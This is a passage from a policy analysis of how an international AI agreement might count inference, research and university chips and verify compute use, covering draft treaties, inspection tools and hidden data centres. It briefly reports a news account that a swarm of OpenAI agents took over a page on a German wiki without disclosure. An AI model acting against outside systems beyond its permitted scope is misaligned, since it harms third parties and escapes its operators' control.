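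AI companies already use agents this way in their own research. OpenAI reported that agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked before June 2026, but that by mid-August they ran 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI also claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines, according to Fortune (2026), as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

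The figure of 3.1 measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. Jungco (2026) cautions in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure may sound like three extra researchers for each human researcher.

Anthropic says its Claude models write more than 80 percent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline put the share above 90 percent. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in code output but cautioned that this overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an outside evaluation by METR, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

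OpenAI and Anthropic reported the figures on their own research themselves, and both sell the models in question. The figures are better evidence that the companies use a lot of inference for research than of how much this speeds it up. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck, so doubling the number of agents would probably less than double the progress. By a more modest outside measure, reported by The Next Web, Anthropic's coding agent produced 4.5 percent of public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

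There is also some evidence that agents have acted against other people's computer systems. Fortune reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. The target was minor, and the incident is poor evidence of what a state could do on purpose. But many copies of a model acted together on a system outside the company, and a limit on training chips would not restrict how many copies a state could run.

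Agents that do AI research also weaken the case for counting only training chips. A state could have the same number of training chips as its rival but use a larger inference fleet to find better training methods. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pre-training but accepted that agreements might later have to cover inference. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states should be able to check both development and mass deployment that use thousands of chips for several months.

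The right weight for an inference chip would then depend on what the two states wanted to limit. For a TPU 8i, it might be less than one unit in a count of training capacity and more than one in a count of how many agents a state can run. The same problem affected the Senate committee's fractions for the Backfire and the FB-111, because payload and range gave different ratios.

### The cost of taking chips from users

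Defenders of an exemption can reply that a company loses money when it takes chips away from its customers. DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. Zhidongxi reported that DeepSeek would have had revenue of $562,027 on the same day in February 2025, or about $310 a chip, if it had charged the R1 price for every token. At that rate, a company that took 100,000 such chips out of service for 90 days would forgo about $2.8 billion.

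DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower, since it offered free access and night-time discounts and charged less for V3. The estimate also uses early-2025 prices. On the other hand, it leaves out customers who move to a competitor and don't return. A company would hesitate to accept losses of that size, but a government that feared falling behind in a military contest might cover them.

Users might also notice if chips were diverted from serving them to a secret training run. A rival state can subscribe to a chatbot, measure how fast it answers and watch for lower usage limits or higher prices. But it could not easily tell whether the cause was a secret training run, a popular new product, a broken cooling system or a company saving money. Much business use is also under private contracts, so a foreign subscriber would not see changes in that service.

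Taking chips away from consumers costs the most, and is most likely to be noticed, when the chips are used for a long pre-training run, which needs all of their capacity day and night for weeks. The cost and risk are much smaller for rollout and research agents, which can stop when users return. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night because few people were using them, so it gave up little revenue and its customers had little reason to notice.

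## University and public research clusters

Universities and government laboratories train models on the same chips as chatbot companies, but most have far fewer chips and publish much of their work. A state that wouldn't exempt commercial chips might still agree to leave research chips out of a parity count. But some of the biggest public machines belong to institutions that do military work, and an owner can describe almost any use of a chip as research.

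### How big the public machines are

Operators' headline performance figures are a poor guide to a cluster's size. Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025 as Britain's most powerful supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Each chip computes about as fast as an H100. IT-Online (2025) puts the whole machine's "AI performance" at 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10^18 calculations a second. At 10^15 calculations a second per H100, that would be 21,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the number of chips. The larger figure presumably assumes less precise numbers, which the chips can process faster. Two states would have to agree on one precision before counting.

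Choosing between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers as the measure could nearly double the counted size of LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that has led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers since June 2026. Jack Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) gives it a peak of 11 exaflops with 16-bit numbers and 40.2 with 8-bit ones. An H100 only doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers, so LineShine equals about 11,000 H100s at 16 bits and 20,000 at 8 bits. A treaty that counted only listed types of AI chip would leave LineShine out, because it has no separate AI chips. Its central processors have built-in circuits for the matrix multiplication that AI depends on.

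The table uses 16-bit precision. The figures for El Capitan, JUPITER and Alps come from Epoch AI, and the number of chips in Delta, a more typical university machine, comes from State of AI's *Compute Index*. The figure for Lux is based on its 8-bit speed of 20 exaflops, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) describes the plan for Cloud Brain III. According to Huawei (2026), the machine led a ranking of storage systems in June 2026, so at least part of it is running. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) describes its platform as "10,000P", meaning 10,000 petaflops (10 exaflops). If either Chinese figure is for 8-bit precision, its entry should be half as large.

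| Machine | Host | Hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 44,544 AMD chips | 44,000 |
| JUPITER | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 23,536 GH200s | 24,000 |
| Cloud Brain III | Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | Huawei chips | up to 16,000, as planned |
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China | Central processors only | 11,000 |
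| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,752 GH200s | 11,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | Over 4,000 AMD chips | 10,000 |
| AI Public Computing Platform | City of Beijing, China | Not stated | 10,000 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, UK | 5,448 GH200s | 5,400 |
| Delta | University of Illinois, US | 440 Nvidia A100s | 140 |

The nine public machines total about 131,000. Two commercial sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have 2.12 million, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), so the nine equal about 6 percent of those two. A U.S.-China count would also exclude the British, German and Swiss machines unless the United States had to include friendly countries' computers.

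### Why a state might leave research out

Public machines are a small and shrinking share of the total. In Pilz and colleagues' catalogue, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), governments and universities owned about 60 percent of capacity in 2019 and 15 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is probably too high, because companies are less likely to publish details of their systems. Epoch AI calculates that public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year over the period and private capacity 2.7-fold. Another year at those rates would bring the public share down to about 11 percent.

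Counting research clusters would also hurt universities in particular. Each university chip would take up room under the ceiling that a company or the armed forces could have used, much as each Backfire counted would have meant one fewer missile for the Soviets. A government short of room might well cut university chips first, although those would worry its rival least.

Supporters can add that a training run is hard to hide on a shared machine. A scheduling program divides the chips among many projects for hours or days at a time. Someone who took the whole machine for three months would push out the other users, and some of them would complain. Isambard, for example, is open to academics, companies and start-ups. Researchers also want to publish, which gives a rival information it would otherwise have to collect. Fourteen submissions connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for work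 on supercomputers, used LineShine, and Dongarra could describe its memory and network in detail, though he could not say who makes its processors.

The argument that these clusters are shared among many users is the weaker of the two. One drug-screening project ran on 20,480 of LineShine's roughly 22,700 nodes (its individual computers) for 22.6 hours. That is much shorter than a frontier training run, but the scheduler evidently doesn't stop one project from taking 90 percent of the machine. Outsiders also can't see the job queue, and a government that wanted to keep a run secret could tell the operator to list it as maintenance.

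### What the larger machines could train

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the best openly available models of the time, on 16,384 H100s. JUPITER has about one and a half times as much computing power as that cluster, and El Capitan has 2.7 times as much. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips, fewer than half as many as Isambard has. Beijing's city government advertises its platform partly for how efficiently companies can train trillion-parameter models on it.

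None of these machines could now keep up with frontier AI training. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, and El Capitan has less than 2 percent of that. If the agreement only concerned frontier training, it could safely leave out most existing public machines. Leaving them out would be less safe for a state worried about military uses, because a model for finding targets in satellite images may need only a small fraction of El Capitan's computing power.

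Future public machines will be harder to dismiss because they will be much larger. Argonne, an American national laboratory, plans a machine called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Solstice would be nearly twice the size of the nine machines in the table combined. The European Union wants five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each to train and run frontier models, according to interface, a European think tank. Governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. An exemption that looked harmless in 2025 could cover several of the world's larger training clusters a few years later.

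Many of these projects mix public and private money, so a state could also move commercial chips into the exempt category. A European fund is to pay about a third of the capital costs of each gigafactory. Pilz and colleagues' catalogue classes a private project as "Public/Private" once a government supplies more than 25 percent of the funding. If a treaty used that definition and exempted the mixed category, raising a subsidy from 24 to 26 percent would remove a whole cluster from the count.

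About half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science, and the rest to AMD, which makes its chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). A research exemption for Lux would therefore let AMD use about 5,000 uncounted H100-equivalents. The arrangement is not improper, but a state could deliberately use the same one to exempt a company's computing power, by selling the company's cluster to a public institute and letting the company rent most of it back.

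### Who counts as academic

University management is a bad test of whether a laboratory is civilian. Lawrence Livermore designs nuclear weapons and uses its El Capitan supercomputer mainly to simulate them, yet the University of California is a partner in the company that runs the laboratory. Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run a large laboratory that works mostly for the US military. In China, seven universities, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, belong to the ministry that oversees the defence industry but also teach tens of thousands of ordinary students.

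Official descriptions of a machine's purpose don't reliably show how it will be used, either. A British minister said at Isambard's launch that AI would contribute to "stronger national security", and NVIDIA (2025) wrote that Solstice would support "security, science and energy applications". I would not treat either phrase as evidence of weapons work, because politicians and suppliers give many reasons to justify an expensive computer.

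A stricter test might exempt a machine only if its owner has no weapons programme and its users can publish their results. El Capitan clearly fails this test. Lux probably passes if its owner is Oak Ridge, but not if its owner is the Energy Department, which also runs the American nuclear weapons programme. Solstice is even harder to classify. Its partners include two companies and Argonne, which UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* describes as affiliated with the University of Chicago. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on large supercomputers, finds it unclear who is paying for the machine or where it will stand.

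LineShine does better than El Capitan on publication. Dongarra lists work on climate, drugs and earthquakes and mentions no military projects, though an air force could also use the simulations of airflow around a complete aircraft. LineShine's ownership is more contentious. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) says the university led the project, and the chief designer directs the national supercomputing centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Guangzhou centre in 2015 and the Shenzhen centre in 2021, alleging that they supported weapons or military programmes. These allegations come from a rival and aren't proof, but the US would be very unlikely to exempt a machine at a centre it has blacklisted.

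Beijing could then apply the same standard to the Energy Department and count every machine in its laboratories. By the table's figures, applying the standard to both countries would add 54,000 H100-equivalents to the American total (El Capitan and Lux) and 11,000 to the Chinese total. If the two sides judged each laboratory separately, either could keep its next machine out of the count by setting up a new civilian institute to own it.

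### Ten clusters under a threshold

A size threshold avoids these arguments because it applies equally to a weapons laboratory and a medical school. If the two states excluded research clusters below a hypothetical threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents, Isambard would narrowly count, while a university with 4,900 would not.

At 40 percent of full speed, that university's cluster could do about 2 × 10^18 calculations a second. A run of 4 × 10^25, roughly what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, would take it 236 days. Ten such clusters have 49,000 H100-equivalents, more than El Capitan, and there are two ways to combine them:

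- If the universities link the clusters, using methods like DiLoCo, the run takes 24 days, or 30 if the slow connections waste a fifth of the computing power.
- If they use the clusters in turn, each trains the model for 24 days and sends it to the next. Sending the 16 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in training over a 10-gigabit link takes 3.6 hours. The run still lasts about 236 days, but no university gives up its machine for more than a month.

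Using the clusters one after another would be too slow for a state in a race. Doing so would mainly help a state evade a limit on how much training any one cluster could do. Linked clusters are a greater worry, especially for reinforcement learning.

How much research computing counts toward a state's total depends largely on whether the threshold applies to a site, an owner or a state. The first two rules in the table count a cluster in full once it reaches 5,000. The third exempts the first 20,000 across all of a state's research clusters and counts only the excess.

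| How the 49,000 are arranged | Counted per site | Counted per owner | Counted per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten universities, ten sites | 0 | 0 | 29,000 |
| One agency, ten sites | 0 | 49,000 | 29,000 |
| Ten universities sharing one building | 49,000 | 0 | 29,000 |
| One agency, one building | 49,000 | 49,000 | 29,000 |

A threshold per site is the easiest to check, but it gives a state a reason to spread its chips out. The states would also have to define a site. Epoch AI groups buildings into one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart. For its separate list of chip clusters, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* requires a continuous campus. Two halls 8 km apart could be one site or two, depending on the definition, and a university with 4,900 H100-equivalents in each would have either all 9,800 counted or none.

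A threshold per owner stops an agency from avoiding the count by scattering its own machines, but a government that controls its universities can divide the chips among them. Of the three rules, only the allowance per state produces the same total however a state arranges its clusters. But it requires each government to declare every small cluster, and a rival would struggle to verify those declarations. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 4,900 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, compared with 824 megawatts at Stargate Abilene, so satellite analysts could easily miss them.

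The first two rules also give a university good reason to stop at 4,999, because growing from 4,900 to 5,000 would add all 5,000 to its state's total. Counting only the excess over 5,000 would remove that incentive, but it would also exempt the first 5,000 in every large cluster.

The right threshold will change too. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 5,000 was then a sixteenth of the record, and it is now less than a two-hundredth of the average for Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold. But developers also keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower it, and the two states might disagree about which matters more.

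Ten hidden university clusters are a tolerable error in a count in the millions. Under a ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents, they amount to 1 percent, and a state would need about a hundred to gain 10 percent. A hundred universities with nearly identical clusters just below the limit would look suspicious, but China at least has the beginnings of a system that could pool them. Its national computing network already helps match supply and demand among more than 7,000 "computing entities", according to the Digital China Summit (2025), a government-backed conference. Most of these may be small or have few AI chips. If 100 of them had 4,900 H100-equivalents each, a per-site threshold would miss 490,000, while the per-state allowance would exempt only 20,000, provided Beijing declared the rest.

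## How draft AI agreements handle capacity that could be repurposed

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have worked out how an agreement could treat chips that answer users' questions today but could train a frontier model next month. The main proposals would restrict what the chips do, regardless of which state has more of them, so a registered data centre wouldn't count against a national limit. Moscow resisted counting the Backfire because it would have had to give up another weapon for each one counted. Under these proposals, the owner of a declared cloud data centre would instead have to accept inspections for as long as the agreement lasted.

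### Which civilian chips the proposals cover

Scher and Thiergart studied how two states could check a limit on large training runs. They would exclude most gaming chips and ordinary processors, following the definition of an AI chip in American export rules. Inspectors would then separate chips that can't contribute to a large run from chips whose use they have to verify. Scher and Thiergart also wanted to exempt small data centres but doubted this would be safe, because small sites can train a model together.

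Baker and colleagues' threshold, thousands of chips for several months, excludes a university that trains a modest model for a week. But duration is an awkward test because 100,000 chips can do as much computation in four and a half days as 5,000 chips do in 90, and a rival has much less time to notice the shorter run. A limit of 450,000 chip-days would cover both.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and wrote a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft sets limits on the total number of calculations in a training run:

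- It bans runs above 10^24.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval in advance, and inspectors monitor them.
- Smaller runs are free of oversight.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may use at most 10^23.

The limits are low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 calculations by the draft's figures. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would take 42 minutes to use up the allowance for retraining an old model. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

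The draft also requires each state to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. It also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, which includes a cluster of ten H200s, even though they compute only as fast as ten H100s. Chips in different places count as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same job. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, much as SALT II counted weapons under repair.

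| Civilian chips | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers | Mostly exempt | Exempt | Exempt up to 16 H100-equivalents |
| University clusters | Monitored if they could contribute to a large run | Exempt unless they use thousands of chips for months | Declared above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Large chatbot services | Monitored, and free to continue if the owner can show they aren't training | Declared, with possible rules on the models they run | Declared and inspected, but free to run existing models |
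| Medical and self-driving systems | No special rule | No special rule | Exceptions possible, even above the training limit |

Under the draft, the University of Illinois would have to move its Delta machine to a shared facility, because Delta has only 140 H100-equivalents and clusters below 1,000 are too numerous to inspect where they are. The university could still own the chips and use them remotely. The draft covers every supercomputer, so it would apply to LineShine even though that machine has no separate AI chips.

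Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. A nuclear weapons laboratory might then face less intrusive checks than a chatbot company, so a state that wanted to cheat would have reason to do the work at such a laboratory. The drafters concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

One clause lets the draft's governing council, initially just the United States and China, cap the world's annual production of AI chips. This is the closest the draft comes to limiting numbers, but a worldwide cap would not make the two states' holdings equal.

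### The tools and their readiness

The simplest tool is a register of chips, which shows where the chips are but not what they compute. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its clusters, along with their network connections. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could count the chips, check the serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Scher and Thiergart thought states could start such inspections immediately if they were willing to allow access.

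For that, the operator could keep a second register of the work its chips do, with the data, the settings and regular saved copies of the model. In partial re-running, an inspector picks a stretch of the declared work, repeats the calculations from one saved copy and compares the result with the next. If an operator has faked 5 percent of the entries and the inspector repeats 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. If the register has 10,000 entries of equal size, repeating 60 takes 0.6 percent of the original computing.

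Re-running a logged job can expose a false entry, but not work the operator left out of the log. Identical jobs can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors would have to accept near matches. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, how to detect code and data designed to pass such a check.

Workload classification uses outside measurements, such as power draw and network traffic, to tell training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers can do this in cooperative cloud environments, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when someone spreads a training run across several providers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses disguise by measuring the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, including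 during periods of training hidden inside declared serving. The test used one type of chip in a laboratory, so it does not establish that the method would work in a data centre whose owner controls the cooling, the software and the timing of every job.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could make training resemble serving by letting it take just 20 percent longer, which would stretch a 30-day run to 36 days. They want verification to make a banned run more than a hundred times as slow or costly. They propose letting inspectors briefly read the code of an approved job while recording its power use and traffic. If later measurements don't match that recording, inspectors can ask to see the code again.

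*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that inspectors would have raw evidence for checking an operator's claims. It leaves undeclared computing to other methods.

Limits on networking, such as slow links between groups of 128 chips, would work regardless of what the operator logged. Inspectors can check the cables and switches without seeing any code. But the limits would hamper some legitimate services, such as those that handle video, and would be less effective against low-communication training methods like DiLoCo.

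A more ambitious idea is to seal each AI chip in a box with a small security processor that records or restricts what the chip does. The box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Each state would have to trust that the other had not built a secret weakness into the processor.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of feasibility and development time from November 2024.

| Tool | Feasibility | Development time | Main weakness |
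|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year | Misses chips that nobody declares |
| Register of the work chips do | High | Under 1 year | Contains commercial secrets |
| Network limits | High | Under 1 year | Weaker against training that needs little communication |
| Power and traffic recordings, with brief access to code | High | Under 2 years | Inspectors must repeat them when the work changes |
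| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Always leaves some work unexplained |
| Partial re-running | Medium | 1–5 years | Needs a computing centre that both states trust |
| Security processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Needs new hardware on a very large scale |

Several of these periods have now passed, but they are estimates of how long development would take, and few governments or companies have treated the work as urgent. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure governance features inside chips since a 2024 study, and thought the best versions were still two to five years away.

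Baker and colleagues found that the methods closest to ready were whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### What a 5 percent gap can hide

Compute accounting combines these checks. The inspectors estimate how much work a set of chips could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and ask whether the remainder is enough for a banned run. For 100,000 chips at 10^15 calculations a second, running at 40 percent of full speed for 30 days, the total is:

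100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

If the inspectors can account for 95 percent of this, about 5 × 10^24 operations remain unexplained. That is five times the size at which the draft treaty bans new training runs, and more than DeepSeek used to train V3. It is equivalent to 5,000 chips working on something else all month.

The inspectors would have to account for just over 99 percent of the month's work to get the remainder below 10^24. For a year of work in the same data centre, they would have to account for 99.92 percent. A percentage error that seems small in a count of chips can therefore be far too large for a fixed limit on training, particularly when the limit is low and the state has millions of chips.

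Some of the gap between declared and performed calculations is normal, because chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid using memory to store the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 calculations for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who sees the larger total can't easily tell whether the extra 5 × 10^24 calculations were repeats or were used for a second model.

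The assumed efficiency matters even more than the 5 percent gap. If the chips run at 45 percent efficiency while the operator claims 40, they can do an extra 1.3 × 10^25 calculations a month, two and a half times as many as the gap allows. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's efficiency and power draw on a given cluster as an open problem. Analysts estimating the Backfire's range faced a similar difficulty with its engines.

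Network limits could make the accounting manageable. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 chips serve users in groups whose outside links inspectors have confirmed are too slow for a large training run. The inspectors then need detailed accounts for only the other 10,000. A 5 percent gap in those accounts would be about 5 × 10^23 calculations, half the draft's limit. The operator could no longer use the whole fleet for training at night, as DeepSeek did with some of its servers, and would presumably want something in return.

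### Conversion time against warning time

Conversion time, or how long a state needs to put uncounted capacity to the limited use, matters only in comparison with how quickly a rival can react. The rival can stop a run before it finishes if:

conversion time + running time > detection time + response time

A training run of 4 × 10^25 calculations, about as large as the one for Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model, takes 12 days on the same 100,000 chips. Suppose that reassigning the chips through software takes one day, replacing slow network links takes 90 days, and a rival needs 14 days to respond effectively once it knows. With inspectors and sensors on site, the rival finds out after one day. If it relies on the register's updates, it may have to wait 90 days.

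| Type of conversion | Conversion plus run | With monitoring on site (1 + 14 days) | With updates every 90 days (90 + 14 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reassignment | 13 days | Rival is 2 days late | Rival is 91 days late |
| Rewiring | 102 days | Rival has 87 days to spare | Rival is 2 days late |

The conversion and response times are invented, but the comparison shows why early detection isn't enough when a fleet needs only new software to be converted. The rival in the first row knows about the violation for 12 days before the run ends. It would need a faster response, such as inspectors with authority to cut the power. If they could cut it within a day of noticing the violation, the run would last no more than a day.

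The draft treaty's procedure would be hard to complete even within the assumed 14 days. An accused state has five days to explain itself. If the council then calls for a special inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site, but the council has no deadline for deciding whether to call for one.

A lower training limit leaves even less time to respond. The same cluster could reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 calculations in seven hours. No government is likely to notice a violation, agree on what it means and act in that time. To prevent violations, the draft would therefore require both American and Chinese inspectors to be present and approve any run above 10^22 calculations in writing before it began.

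The need for rewiring gives a rival much more time to respond only if the work really takes 90 days. A state could shorten that time by storing switches and cables next door, training crews and designing the racks for a quick change, without altering any declared connection. The 1922 naval treaty addressed this problem by restricting peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships. An AI agreement that relied on slow networks would need a similar restriction, and inspectors would have to distinguish a stockpile for conversion from ordinary spare parts.

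Switching chips from serving chatbot users to running research agents takes almost no time and requires no training run. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because, as of August 2025, they didn't think existing models could speed up AI research much. They warned that once models could, an agreement would have to control inference too, and that checking it might become very expensive or impossible. Their assumption about what models can do is weaker now that agents are at work inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

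### Commercial secrets

An AI company might well refuse to show its training methods to a foreign inspector. The draft treaty would require it to disclose all the code and data for any run above 10^22 calculations, under supervision and with a record of who looked at what. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but experts among them could still remember useful ideas.

Partial re-running would send the same material to a trusted computing centre, which would report only whether the work matched the declaration, so in principle neither government would learn anything else. But, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, model parameters might by then be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and one hidden flaw in the centre could expose them. Checking a chatbot service this way would also mean replaying users' private conversations.

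Network limits and chip counts reveal far less, so a company would probably accept them sooner. They can show that a group of chips isn't part of a large conventional training run, but not whether a permitted run uses a banned method or whether agents are doing research. How much secrecy the companies must give up therefore depends on what the two states decide to limit.

### Data centres that nobody declares

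Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would not detect hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus most on monitoring chips in known facilities, with fewer policies for finding hidden sites.

The scale of the problem is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had located facilities holding roughly 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 15 percent. It could match 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and Epoch AI was working from public information about large sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But a government can't verify that its rival has declared everything if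 it doesn't know how many chips exist and where they went.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 9,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would cross the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations in a little over three days. The same site would need 129 days to train a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1. Satellite searches therefore help somewhat to enforce a limit near the present frontier, but very little to enforce the draft's much lower limit.

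Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors follow every new chip into a declared facility, any hidden stock can't easily grow and will gradually wear out. Tracking new chips won't find those a state has already hidden, and China's own chip industry gives it a source that other countries don't control. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

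The draft treaty also allows up to 20 special inspections a year in each state, but its council must approve each one by consensus. With only the United States and China on the council, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Both states would keep their own intelligence efforts, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the veto still makes these inspections a weak reassurance about hidden sites.

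### When training needs fewer chips

The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would then take about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two, if the training time stayed the same. Soon after that, a secret cluster would be too small for satellites to find reliably, and about eight years from today 16 chips would be enough.

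Progress may also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A second invention with the same effect would let about 14,000 chips do work that had required 100,000, and it could come with little warning.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites would fail first, and that monitoring known chips would hold up better because inspectors check each chip separately and can shut down a whole facility if they are in doubt. This depends on how complete the checks are. If inspectors can't explain 5 percent of a data centre's work, then after two years of such progress the unexplained 5 × 10^24 calculations could produce a model that now takes about 4.7 × 10^25, more than the largest Llama 3.1 model required. The accounting would be less reliable for its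 purpose, even though the measurements were as accurate as before.

The draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training outside monitored facilities, so that its thresholds stay useful. Work like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo could fall under the last category, although Google presents it as a way to keep training going when hardware fails. Inspectors would interview researchers and track their job changes. The drafters estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so this monitoring is conceivable, but it would be far more intrusive than listing data centres. Without the research restrictions, the two states would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more buildings.

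### If a state converts openly

Most of these tools are meant to catch a state that cheats in secret. In a serious crisis, though, a government might expel the inspectors and order its cloud companies to start training. Its rival would know at once, and what mattered then would be how the rival could respond and how much convertible capacity each side had.

The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that time, the departing state must ship its large clusters out of the country or make them permanently unusable. If it goes ahead with dangerous AI work, other states may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack. A state leaving because it felt threatened would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. The drafters note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. The notice period is also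 of little use when the conversion and the training run take 13 days in total.

Scher and colleagues considered a stronger remedy, destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them. A state might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided that keeping the chips was probably worth the shorter warning, because existing AI services are useful and they thought inspectors could monitor the chips well. That judgement is reasonable for secret cheating but much harder to defend for a crisis, when a state would learn from monitoring only that it was about to fall behind.

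They also describe ways to make open conversion physically harder. Each state could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Either would cut the response time to almost nothing, but would also let the American and Chinese governments shut down the computers behind each other's hospitals and banks. A government that expected a war might want to use its switch first.

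A less drastic option is to put important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them if either state broke the agreement. Neither government has shown any wish to put its most important computers under another country's control. Chinese companies already rent large clusters in Johor, but they went there because of American export controls.

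## One inventory counted under five rules

Suppose two states, A and B, own the same kinds of AI chips in very different amounts. The figures are invented, and the tables and equations give them in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Main use | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 | 100 |
| Frontier training | 1,500 | 400 |
| Serving consumers | 2,000 | 300 |
| General cloud | 1,300 | 150 |
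| Academic | 100 | 50 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **1,000** |

The serving, cloud and academic chips are the borderline items. A has 3.4 million of them and B has 500,000.

| Counting rule | State A | State B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 100 + 1,500 + 2,000 + 1,300 + 100 = 5,000 | 100 + 400 + 300 + 150 + 50 = 1,000 | 5.0 to 1 |
| Government only | 100 | 100 | 1.0 to 1 |
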